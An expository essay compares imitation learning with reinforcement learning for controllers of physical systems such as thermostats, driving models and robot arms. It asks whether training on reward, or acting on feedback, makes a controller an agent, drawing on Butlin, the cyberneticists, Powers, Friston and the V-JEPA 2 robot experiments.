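# Imitation-trained and reward-trained controllers of physical systems: where agency comes from

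## Two ways to train a controller, and three tests for agency

A controller is a system that reads measurements of a physical process and sends commands to it. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on or off. Cruise control regulates a car's speed, and the computers that steer robot arms or hold a plasma in place use more sensors and send far more commands per second. Engineers wrote the rules of most such controllers by hand, but they increasingly train them instead, mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, the controller learns to copy a demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour serves as the model (most of the literature uses the term "expert"). In reinforcement learning, a number called the reward scores what the controller does, and training adjusts the controller to increase its total reward.

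Researchers often call a trained controller an agent, whether it learned by imitation or from reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses "embodied agents" for robots and virtual characters trained either way. Often the word means only "the thing that acts". In a stronger sense, an agent pursues something and a mere mechanism does not, and the training method seems to matter for agency of this kind. A controller trained by imitation seems only to repeat what it was shown, while one trained by reward seems to have something to aim at. Whether this impression is correct depends on some distinctions that are easy to blur.

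### Policies and loops

A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. A thermostat's policy is short: turn the burner on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and otherwise leave it unchanged. A trained policy may be a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but it also maps observations to actions.

A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning keeps to those hours even if someone has left a window open. Engineers call this open-loop control, and they call what the thermostat does closed-loop or feedback control. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write an open-loop command as u(t) = ℓ(x(t₀), t), a function of the starting state and the time, and a closed-loop command as u(t) = π(x(t), t), a function of the current state and the time. With an exact model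 and no disturbances, the best controller of each kind produces the same behaviour, but their behaviour differs when something unexpected happens. In the textbook's example, wind pushes a robot off course as it crosses a grid towards a goal. A fixed list of moves then misses the goal, but a closed-loop policy still reaches it because it has an action for every square.

Closing the loop therefore means letting a policy's actions change what it observes next. Driving researchers also use "open loop" for a kind of test, which causes some confusion. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an open-loop evaluation in which a model plans from recorded scenes. The model may well read camera images at every step, but its plans have no effect on the scenes that follow.

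A benchmark can hide many failures when a model's driving doesn't affect what it sees next. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked at four driving models whose plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of turns in a benchmark of this type. When each model's driving determined what it saw next, they completed 9 to 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model and the simulator.

### What each method optimises

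Suppose a resident has worked the boiler by hand all winter, and a logger has recorded every minute what the thermometer showed and what the resident did. Call the observation o, the action a and the whole record D. Behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, looks for the policy π that minimises

−E[log π(a|o)], with the pairs (o, a) drawn from D.

Here π(a|o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, and E is the average over the record. The penalty for each minute is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the resident's actual choice. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Minimising the average penalty makes the resident's record as probable as possible under the policy. For actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, engineers often minimise the squared difference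 between the predicted and demonstrated actions. The observation can be the latest reading or a whole history of readings. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write the objective with the history and a description of the task.

This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train programs to label photographs, with the demonstrator's action as the label. The room's response to each action enters only as the next observation, which is paired with the next action. The expression contains no term that gives a warm room a better score than a cold one.

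Reinforcement learning starts from a score. For the house, the reward might be minus the squared distance from 20 degrees, less a charge for gas. The policy should then maximise

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], over the trajectories that π itself produces.

A trajectory is one run of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 all rewards count equally. Training on reward provides no labels for the right action. Reward may also arrive late, as in chess, where the result comes only at the end and the training algorithm has to work out which moves led to it.

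Besides the reward, the two expressions differ in what they average over. The cloning objective averages over D, which stays the same whatever the policy does. The return is an average over trajectories, whose probabilities depend on the policy. Gammelli and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the world responds as it does. Changing the policy therefore changes how much each trajectory counts in the average. So the consequences of the policy's own actions are part of what reinforcement learning optimises, but not of what cloning optimises.

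The choice between the two methods often depends on engineering effort and risk. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LEROBOT*, a software library for robot learning, point out that cloning spares the engineer from designing a reward and reduces the risk of letting a robot explore. Rewards are hard to write, and an optimiser may exploit a careless one in ways its designer did not intend.

The two methods can produce the same kind of controller. A reward-trained policy, like a cloned one, usually maps observations to actions. It need not receive any reward while it runs, and it does not necessarily contain a description of the reward it was trained on.

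### Acting in a loop and learning in one

People often confuse the question of whether a trained controller's policy acts in a loop when in use with the question of whether the controller's own actions helped produce its training data.

A thermostat cloned from the resident's record closes the loop in use without ever having interacted during training. Every reading in D followed from something the resident did, so the thermostat's actions had no part in its training. Once installed, it lights the burner, the room warms, and the next reading reflects its own action. Conversely, a robot arm could learn a fixed sequence of motor commands for throwing a ball by trial and error, then replay it without using observations. Gao, Gautam and colleagues make the same distinction between execution, in which new observations change the next action while the parameters stay fixed, and training, in which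 records change the parameters.

Crossing the source of the learning signal with the source of the data gives four cases.

| | Training data come from fixed records | The policy's own actions produce some of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying a demonstrator** | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
| **Raising reward** | Offline reinforcement learning | Online reinforcement learning |

DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the learner act, has the demonstrator label the states the learner reaches with the right action, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a log of someone else's actions and their outcomes, so it has no evidence about outcomes missing from the log. The survey also classes decision transformers as offline reinforcement learning. These are sequence models that predict actions given a requested return. Online reinforcement learning gathers new experience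 with the current policy, which takes time, wears the robot and requires work to reset it after each attempt.

All four methods can produce a policy that runs in a closed loop, and a single controller can be trained with more than one of them. Gao, Gao and colleagues trained their own driving model first on driving logs and then with DAgger in a simulator. This moved it from the left column to the right without using a reward.

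People arguing about agency usually compare a cloned robot with one that learned by trial and error. These lie on the table's diagonal, so they differ in both objective and source of data. When the second robot looks more purposeful, people credit the reward, but the data could also explain the difference. DAgger and offline reinforcement learning each change only the objective or only the data source, which makes them more informative than their modest place in popular accounts suggests.

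### Three tests

Writers on agency define it differently. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) collects several definitions from recent work: goal-directedness, a first-person perspective or ownership of decisions, independence in acting towards goals, an ability to model oneself or one's surroundings, and action that arises from internal mental models. A thermostat is arguably goal-directed in the weakest sense, but there is little case that it meets the other definitions. Three tests cover the points of disagreement that an engineer could check on a controller.

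The disturbance test checks whether the controller returns the system to the same outcome after a push. The test comes from cybernetics. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow treated goal-directedness as a structural property of systems that sense the gap between their current state and a target and use feedback to close it. On this account, the thermostat passes the test and the timer fails because it has no feedback.

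Real controllers seldom pass or fail the disturbance test outright. Gao, Gao and colleagues tested three driving models on junction turns that the models normally completed, disturbing the car at the entry to each turn. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres caused 1 failure in 176 runs. Rotating the car by 4 degrees caused failures in 3 of 17 turns for one model, 5 of 27 for another and 14 of 44 for the third, and only when the car was rotated to a particular side, which differed between models. A controller passes the test for disturbances of some kind and size, so reporting that it passes is of little use without specifying them.

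The adaptation test keeps the pushes the same but changes the effects of the controller's actions. For example, a steering wheel might turn the car the other way, or a gripper might lose half its strength. A controller passes if it changes its behaviour to suit. Correcting errors as before is not enough, because the old correction may now be wrong.

The planning test is whether the controller's policy chooses actions by representing their outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) holds that agency centres on this capacity to represent possible courses of action, assess their consequences and select accordingly, but notes that some work in artificial intelligence extends the word to thermostats.

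Behaviour alone may not show whether a controller plans. Gammelli and colleagues describe two ways a trained controller can choose the best action. It can store how good each state is, predict where every available action would lead, and take the action with the best predicted result. Or it can store how good each action is in each state and take the one with the highest value. If the stored values are exact, both controllers find the same best actions. The controller that predicts next states passes the planning test. The one that compares stored action values is at best a borderline case, because those values summarise how well things would go without representing what would happen. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* similarly objects to definitions based on outward performance, because very different processes can produce it.

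### One rule, two worlds

A system with a single variable is enough to pull the tests apart. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and let u be the change that the controller orders from a heat pump, which can heat or cool. Ignoring leaks through the walls, the next reading is

x′ = x + b·u, and the policy is u = −0.5x.

The number b represents the wiring. With b = 1, the heat pump makes the change the controller commands. When a hot afternoon pushes x to 8, the controller first commands a change of −4, and the readings run 8, 4, 2, 1, so the policy passes the disturbance test.

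Now suppose an installer connects the pump's reversing valve backwards, so that b = −1 and every order to cool heats instead. Starting from x = 8, the controller again orders −4, and x rises to 12. It then orders −6, and x rises to 18, then to 27. The policy fails the adaptation test because it keeps responding to errors in the same way, even though each response now makes the error 50% larger.

Neither sequence depends on where the policy came from. Suppose a demonstrator in the correctly wired house ordered u = −4 at x = 8, −2 at 4 and −1 at 2. Fitting a rule of the form u = −kx to those pairs by least squares gives k = 0.5. Suppose instead that there were no demonstrations and that the reward at each step was −(x² + 2u²), which penalizes discomfort and electricity use, with no discounting. Starting from 8, a rule with k = 0.25 accumulates a total penalty of about 165, while one with k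 = 1, which removes the whole error in one step, accumulates 192. The minimum is 128, at k = 0.5, and the standard formula for such problems, which Gammelli and colleagues derive, gives the same value of k. Cloning and reward training therefore produce the same rule, which fails in the miswired house whichever method produced it.

Retraining would repair it. With b = −1, the same reward favours u = +0.5x. A competent demonstrator in the miswired house would also come to use that rule, and cloning the demonstrator again would copy it. But then the thing that adapts is the controller together with its training process, and anyone applying the test has to state whether they count the two as one system.

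A controller can also adapt with its parameters fixed if it has a memory. Suppose it starts with the estimate b = 1 and updates it after each step by dividing the change it measured by the change it ordered. In the miswired house, it orders −4 and measures +4, so it estimates b as −1 and reverses the sign of its next order. The readings are 8, 12, 6 and 3. Cloning a demonstrator who reasons this way could produce such a rule, and so could reward training across a mixture of well-wired and miswired houses.

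Planning alone does not provide this protection. A planning controller might consider many possible orders, predict the next reading for each by assuming b = 1, and add the penalty for the order to the lowest total achievable from the predicted reading, which for this reward is twice the square of that reading. From 8, ordering nothing scores 128, ordering −8 scores 128 and ordering −4 scores 64, the lowest possible. The controller therefore chooses −4, as the simple rule does, and goes wrong in the same way in the miswired house.

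| Controller | Readings after a push, b = 1 | Readings after a push, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, cloned or reward-trained | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |
| Rule that estimates b from its last step | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 12, 6, 3 |
| Planner that always assumes b = 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |

All three controllers behave alike in a correctly wired house. Rewiring the house shows which one adapts, but identifying the one that plans requires examining its mechanism. A room with one thermometer is too simple to show much difference between training methods. Cars and robot arms have many more states than any demonstrator visits, and in those states imitation and reward training may produce quite different policies. The question is whether training on reward makes a controller of such a system an agent, or whether acting on feedback from the world is enough, however the controller learned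 to do it.

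## The view that training on reward makes a controller an agent

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system's training method determines whether it is an agent. He holds that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning, are not. He is concerned with minimal agency, the most basic distinction between agents and non-agents, and leaves aside human abilities such as planning or reflecting on one's motives.

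### Outputs chosen for what they lead to

Butlin starts from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom an action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's account, a bird that eats red pellets is acting if some state of its visual system tracks red pellets, it has learned to peck when in that state, and it learned this partly because the state tracks the pellets. An ordinary thermostat does not act, because its makers built in the connection between cold and heating. Butlin accepts the learning requirement without fully defending it.

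He then argues that the account counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its training algorithm compared its answer for each photograph with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. The network developed internal patterns that track pandas, for example, and those patterns cause it to answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal and, like a heart, performs a function without being an agent. A thermostat cloned from a resident's record meets the conditions in the same way, since it has learned to light the burner when the reading is low.

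Butlin attributes AlexNet's lack of agency to two features of supervised learning. The feedback gives the correct output for the input just received, and the next input doesn't depend on the system's output. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a score and the next observation, which depends partly on the system's own output. To collect much reward, the system usually has to learn which outputs lead to situations where more reward is available.

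Butlin illustrates this with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the score. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each action, the training algorithm moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose a robot's closed gripper is next to a cup. Nudging the cup earns 1 and ends the attempt. Opening the gripper earns nothing, but it makes possible a grasp worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let each update remove the whole error. The first successful grasp raises the estimate for grasping to 10. The next time the robot opens its gripper, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so opening now has a value of 9 and beats nudging. Nobody labelled opening as correct. Its value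 came from the state it led to.

Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental and defines agency in terms of it. On his definition, an entity is an agent if and only if learning has helped to make at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and that learning process is sensitive to instrumental value. The process is sensitive in this sense if information about how the entity's outputs affect its later inputs influences it, and if its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

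This excludes some systems that receive reward. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner tries several options to find which gives the most reward, but its choices never change its situation, so it has no later inputs to exploit. Butlin doesn't generally count such learners as agents. He also excludes a planner whose programmer supplied the model of the environment, because it has learned nothing. The planning heat pump that always assumes correct wiring would not qualify for this reason, although it passes the planning test.

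Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes several forms of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and that those that search forward through a model are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. R-Max, one of his examples, fills in one table with the state it expects after each action and another with the reward it expects in each state. It then adds up the expected reward for every sequence of actions of a fixed length and takes the first action of the best sequence. If he is right, passing the planning test would make a learned controller a more sophisticated agent, but a controller could fail the test and still be an agent.

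In Butlin's view, running in a closed loop does not make a system an agent. He discusses language models trained to predict the next word of a text. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so an ability to steer later inputs would be helpful. But the model's predictions had no effect on its inputs during training, so it could not have learned to steer them. The same reasoning applies to a cloned controller, whose commands affect its observations only after training.

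### A standard of success

Butlin uses an idea from the philosophy of biology to explain why a system's past matters so much. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Learning from feedback also preserves features because of their effects, so both kinds of training can give functions to the parts of a network. In Butlin's view, only reinforcement learning gives the whole system a goal, because it alone produces systems whose outputs are explained by their contribution to reward over an episode.

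The two kinds of training therefore set different standards of failure. If the resident always overheated the bedroom, a thermostat trained to imitate the resident is working properly when it overheats the bedroom too. A thermostat trained on a reward for comfort is failing if it overheats the bedroom, even if it has always done so.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a similar point about goals. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that language models learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He argued that such training doesn't define the right thing to do and so provides no goal, which he considers the essence of intelligence. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so the learner can check any advice it has received. When Patel suggested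 that a language model's goal is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), Sutton answered that predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

That answer applies to controllers only in part. While an algorithm fits a policy to a record of demonstrations, its predictions don't change the record, but the finished policy's commands move a real arm and so change the world. Only Sutton's point about standards still applies, namely that cloning never scores the policy on where the arm ends up.

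Sutton gave a more physical version of the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Animals can't learn to move by supervised learning, he argued, because nobody gives them examples of how their muscles should twitch. Javed, his former student, added that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. This is less of a problem for robots, because a person steering an arm by remote control records the right commands for that arm. The problem returns if the demonstrator has a different body, or if the arm's joints wear after the recording.

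One might object that a reward written by an engineer is no more the controller's own than a record made by a demonstrator. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada accepts that the reward function comes from outside and that the learner can't revise it through learning. He still treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and the reward function as the agent's aims. In his view, the outside origin of those aims removes moral responsibility but not agency.

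### The two gradients

The difference that Butlin describes is visible in the formulas for training. Many training algorithms repeatedly change a policy's parameters in the direction that most increases the objective, called the gradient and written ∇. For cloning, the gradient is

E[∇log π(a|o)], with the pairs (o, a) drawn from the demonstrator's record.

For reward, in the family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, it is

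E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|oₜ) · Gₜ], over the trajectories that π itself produces.

Here Gₜ is the undiscounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. The term ∇log π(a|o), which appears in both, is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable after observation o. Cloning applies it to the demonstrator's actions, all with a weight of 1, while the policy gradient applies it to the policy's own actions, each weighted by the return that followed.

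*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the two objectives for language models. It describes supervised training as a special case of policy gradient in which the data come from a fixed set and every weight is 1. In its version of the reward objective, the weight is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) gives the same constant weight for a student model that learns from a teacher's outputs. The algebra is the same when the actions are motor commands.

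The policy gradient depends on the effects of actions, even though it contains no formula for the physical world. Taking the logarithm of a trajectory's probability turns the product of the policy's and the world's probabilities into a sum, and the world's terms have zero gradient because they don't contain the policy's parameters. But the world still determines the observations that follow each action and the resulting return, which the algorithm records as it tries actions.

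In the heat pump example, the policy needs some randomness to try different orders, so let it draw each order u from a normal distribution with mean −kx and standard deviation 1. The derivative of log π with respect to k is then −(u + kx)x. At x = 8 and k = 0.5, the mean order is −4. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each episode ends after one order, with a final penalty of twice the square of the new reading, which is the lowest total penalty the later steps could add. Two orders, one on each side of the mean, are enough to show the consequence.

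| Order at x = 8 | Derivative with respect to k | Total penalty, b = 1 | Total penalty, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +8 | 132 | 452 |
| −3 | −8 | 132 | 324 |

In the correctly wired house, the penalties are equal and the two contributions cancel, so k stays at 0.5. In the miswired house, the stronger order gets a larger penalty. The return is minus the penalty, so the average contribution is (−8 × 452 + 8 × 324)/2 = −512, and training lowers k. Averaging over all possible orders gives a gradient of 512(b/2 − k), which is zero at k = 0.5 when b = 1 and at k = −0.5 when b = −1. Retraining on reward after the rewiring therefore reverses the policy.

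The old demonstrations are u = −4 at x = 8, u = −2 at x = 4 and u = −1 at x = 2. The sum of −(u + kx)x over these pairs is 84(1/2 − k), which doesn't contain b. So cloning the old record again leaves k at 0.5, however the pump is wired.

This comparison favours reward training, because it included trying orders in the miswired house, while cloning used only the old log. Training on reward from an old log would also fail to adjust to the rewiring, because every response in the log predates it. Reversing the policy required both a weight that depends on results and new results from which to calculate it.

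Some writers attribute agency mainly to the fresh data. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating reinforcement learning, says that agency enters when a learner's training data come to depend on its own actions. A learner trained with DAgger would count as an agent by that standard, because its actions determine which states the demonstrator labels. It would probably not meet Butlin's standard, because each label still gives the correct action for one state and nothing scores the episode as a whole.

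Cloning can also be rewritten as reinforcement learning, but the distinction remains because the reward depends only on whether the output matches the demonstrator's. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. An output drawn from the policy gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, divided by the probability that the policy gave that output. A matching output with a probability of 0.01 comes up about once in a hundred draws and is counted a hundred times, so its average weight is 1, as in cloning. Patel suggested a looser version of the idea to Sutton when he called next-token prediction "very short-horizon RL". With a reward for matching, an order of −4 at x = 8 gets 1 whether the room then cools to 4 or heats to 12. Butlin's definition requires a learning process that responds to that difference.

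### A demonstrator who has adapted

A clone trained on old demonstrations is a weak test case, because new demonstrations from someone who had adapted to the miswiring would teach it the right rule. More generally, supervised learning can approximate a reward-trained policy from enough examples of its behavior. If the original is an agent, it seems arbitrary to deny that the copy is one.

Butlin still denies that the copy is an agent, because the original learned from the effects of its actions, while the copy only learned to match outputs to inputs. Those effects explain the copy's behaviour only because they shaped the data it was trained on.

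This is consistent, but it means that two thermostats running the rule u = −0.5x can differ in agency even if no disturbance, rewiring or inspection of their mechanism could distinguish them. Butlin accepts that kind of result. He thinks a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

Ordinary copying is a harder case for Butlin's view. A manufacturer can load one robot's reward-trained parameters onto a thousand others that have never practised. If those copies are agents too, it isn't obvious why a robot couldn't also become one through training on a large set of labelled examples. If they aren't, only the first robot is an agent. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations rather than algorithms, but he doesn't discuss this case.

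A more practical reply is that if the wiring changes again, further training on reward can find the new rule, while cloning can't do so until the demonstrator has found it. This is a real advantage, but it belongs to the training process rather than the installed thermostat.

### A policy that no longer receives reward

Engineers often stop training a controller once it performs well enough, then install it with its parameters fixed. It receives no reward after that, so it may seem to be no more an agent than a controller trained by imitation.

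Butlin begins with actions, which he takes to be outputs that a system produces because it has gone through the right kind of learning. On this approach, a system becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one afterwards. He prefers this to defining agents as things that can learn in the right way, because then an untrained system would already be an agent and would stop being one when its engineers froze its weights. Sutton puts more weight on continued learning, and in the 2026 interview he objected to claims that systems whose "weights never change" have expertise.

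Another option is to ignore history and ask whether the system reasons at the moment it acts. Butlin replies that this would group DQN with AlexNet, since neither reasons much about any single output, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons. But DQN differs from AlexNet in two ways. It learned from reward rather than labels, and its outputs affect what it observes next. A robot arm trained by imitation learned from labels, like AlexNet, but affects what it observes next, like DQN. Someone who thinks AlexNet isn't an agent because it never acts on anything can agree with Butlin about AlexNet and still count the arm as an agent.

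## The view that acting on feedback is enough

On an older view than Butlin's, a controller acts purposefully if it uses feedback to get back to its goal when something pushes it off course. It doesn't matter whether the controller learned to do this from reward, from a demonstrator or not at all, so a robot arm trained by imitation can qualify as easily as one trained by reward.

### Purpose as error correction

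During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that became central to the founding of cybernetics. In the essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed classifying behaviour by examining only what goes into an object and what comes out.

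They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. A clock moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but a gun fires just as well at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful". Its behaviour depends on negative feedback, meaning that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. They held that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal, though not always during the movement. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the strike.

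The definition needs the condition about energy to exclude cases like a marble in a bowl, which also returns to the bottom after a push. Near the bottom, the force on the marble is proportional to its displacement and points the other way, much like the heat pump's rule u = −0.5x. But the energy for the marble's return comes from the push, so its behaviour is passive, whereas the heat pump runs on electricity.

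Nothing in the definition refers to training, so Butlin's swamp-born replica of a human would have purposes from its first movement.

Ignoring a system's history makes its failures harder to describe. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a machine that overcorrects can swing further past its target each time. If the heat pump's rule were u = −2.5x, the readings would run 8, −12, 18, −27. The researchers compared this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. The patient presumably still means to drink, but someone who saw only these swings would have little reason to name drinking as the goal. To identify the goal, Butlin can appeal to what a system learned to do, while supporters of the 1943 definition need other evidence, such as the setting on a dial.

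### Controlling a perception

That setting is central to perceptual control theory, which William Powers, a medical physicist and independent scholar of psychology, developed to explain the behaviour of living things. His collected papers, Powers (1989), open with a two-part feedback theory of human behaviour. In this theory, a system acts to keep a perception, meaning a variable that it senses, near a reference value. For the heat pump, the rule becomes

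u = 0.5(r − p),

where p is the temperature that the thermometer shows and r is the reference. With r set to 20, this is the old rule.

Powers argued that organisms vary their responses to control what they sense, whereas many psychologists treat a stimulus as the cause of a response. Suppose sunshine warms the room by 1 degree at every step. The temperature settles 2 degrees above the reference, where each order is −1 and cancels the sun's warming. The controller has no sensor for sunshine, yet its orders track the sunshine closely. Someone who recorded only the orders would learn more about the sunshine than about the controller's goal. Researchers who use the theory find out what a system controls with the disturbance test, in which they disturb a variable and check whether the system's actions cancel the disturbance.

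A clone can acquire a reference value even though cloning only copies actions and never receives the reference. A line fitted to the resident's orders and the thermometer readings crosses zero at 20 degrees, so a clone that follows this line will hold the room there. The reference value is part of the fitted rule, and the clone has no input for changing it.

### A car that acts on its predictions

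Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a prediction where Powers used a reference value. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) applied it to a standard reinforcement learning problem without using a reward signal. A simulated car has to park on a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. A later simulation, in *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing*, confirmed that always driving towards the goal fails.

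The car's controller contains a model that predicts what it will sense, namely its position and speed. Perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy,

F = −log p(s) + D.

Here p(s) is the probability the model assigns to the sensation s. The first term, called surprise, is large when the sensation is improbable. D is never negative and measures how far the controller's estimate of the causes of its sensations is from the best estimate the model allows. Perception reduces D by improving the estimate, while action can reduce surprise by changing the sensation itself.

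If sensations vary around the prediction ŝ with normally distributed noise, surprise equals ½Π(s − ŝ)² plus a constant. Π is the precision, or one divided by the variance of the noise. In this simple case, the controller changes its action a at the rate

−Π(s − ŝ) · ∂s/∂a,

where ∂s/∂a is the effect of the action on the sensation. Suppose the car is standing still and the model predicts a speed of −1, which is backwards. The error s − ŝ is then +1. Because a forward push would increase the speed, ∂s/∂a is positive, and the formula shifts the engine's push backwards. The car reverses because its model predicted that it would be reversing.

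Friston and colleagues instilled that prediction by changing the simulated world. They added forces that depended on the car's position and speed, kept them no stronger than the engine, and adjusted them until they carried the car to the parking place. Then they put the untrained car into this world with its own actions switched off and pushed it at random over 16 trials. From this, the model learned how a car moves in a world that takes it up the hill.

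For the test, the researchers removed the helpful forces, stopped all learning and switched on the car's actions. The model kept predicting the motion it had learned, and the engine supplied the missing forces. The car backed away from the goal, drove up the hill and then continued to push gently, which stopped it from sliding down. When the researchers added a smoothly varying force, like a strong wind, the engine cancelled it and the path hardly changed.

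The car therefore passes the disturbance test for that wind. The experiment didn't test adaptation, because the engine worked normally throughout. If the controller had the wrong sign for ∂s/∂a, the formula would increase the error, as in the miswired house.

A controller can also remove a mismatch by revising its prediction instead of acting on the world. Which it does depends on how much precision it assigns to its predictions. When the researchers gradually lowered the precision of the learned motion, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower settings it dithered at the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest it gave way to gravity.

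As in imitation, the car learned from motions that its own actions did not produce. But a cloned controller learns which push to make in each state, whereas this car learned only how it should move. It found the pushes while driving, including those needed against a wind that was not in its training.

### A robot arm with a picture of its goal

Meta's V-JEPA 2 controls real robot arms by predicting the results of possible actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained an encoder, a network that turns video into grids of numbers, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the system to predict the encoder's numbers for them. Predicting these numbers instead of pixels lets the system ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

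The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control. This network takes recent frames, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next frame. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no information about rewards, tasks or success.

To use the arm, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for actions a that minimise

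‖P(a) − z‖,

where P(a) is the predicted encoding after those actions, z is the encoding of the photograph, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new candidates around them, and repeats this for 10 rounds. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each action takes 16 seconds of computing.

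Frequent replanning makes up for imprecise predictions. In one reaching task, the move with the smallest predicted distance to the goal was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been. The arm covered the rest in later steps by replanning from new pictures.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a behaviour-cloned model that also accepts a goal image. Each system had 10 trials per task in each laboratory.

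| Task | Octo (cloned) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo was trained on far more robot data, with over a million recorded attempts before the researchers trained it further on the same collection that V-JEPA 2-AC drew on. A shortage of demonstrations is therefore an unlikely explanation for its lower scores. But the two systems also differ in their networks and in their training on video, so the comparison doesn't show that planning explains the whole gap. Planning alone wasn't sufficient, because when the team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video-generating model they had adapted to the robot, the system never completed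 a pick-and-place task.

People also did part of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For pick-and-place, they gave it three photographs as goals, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched from one photograph to the next after fixed numbers of steps. The hill-climbing car had to make its detour without intermediate goals.

The arm's sensitivity to camera position bears on the adaptation test. Moving the camera changes how an action appears in the picture, and if the robot's base is out of view, the network can't reliably predict which way the arm will move. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Replanning corrects a prediction that is somewhat wrong, but it can't reliably correct one that has the arm moving in the wrong direction.

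Meta has since improved the method. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) reported in *V-JEPA 2.1* that grasping success was 20 percentage points higher with a better encoder. In October, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) described in *RoboJEPA* predictors of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 robot platforms. Given a single photograph of the final state, the largest predictor succeeded in 67 per cent of grasping trials, 50 per cent of lifting trials and 27 per cent of pick-and-place trials. Each task had 30 trials.

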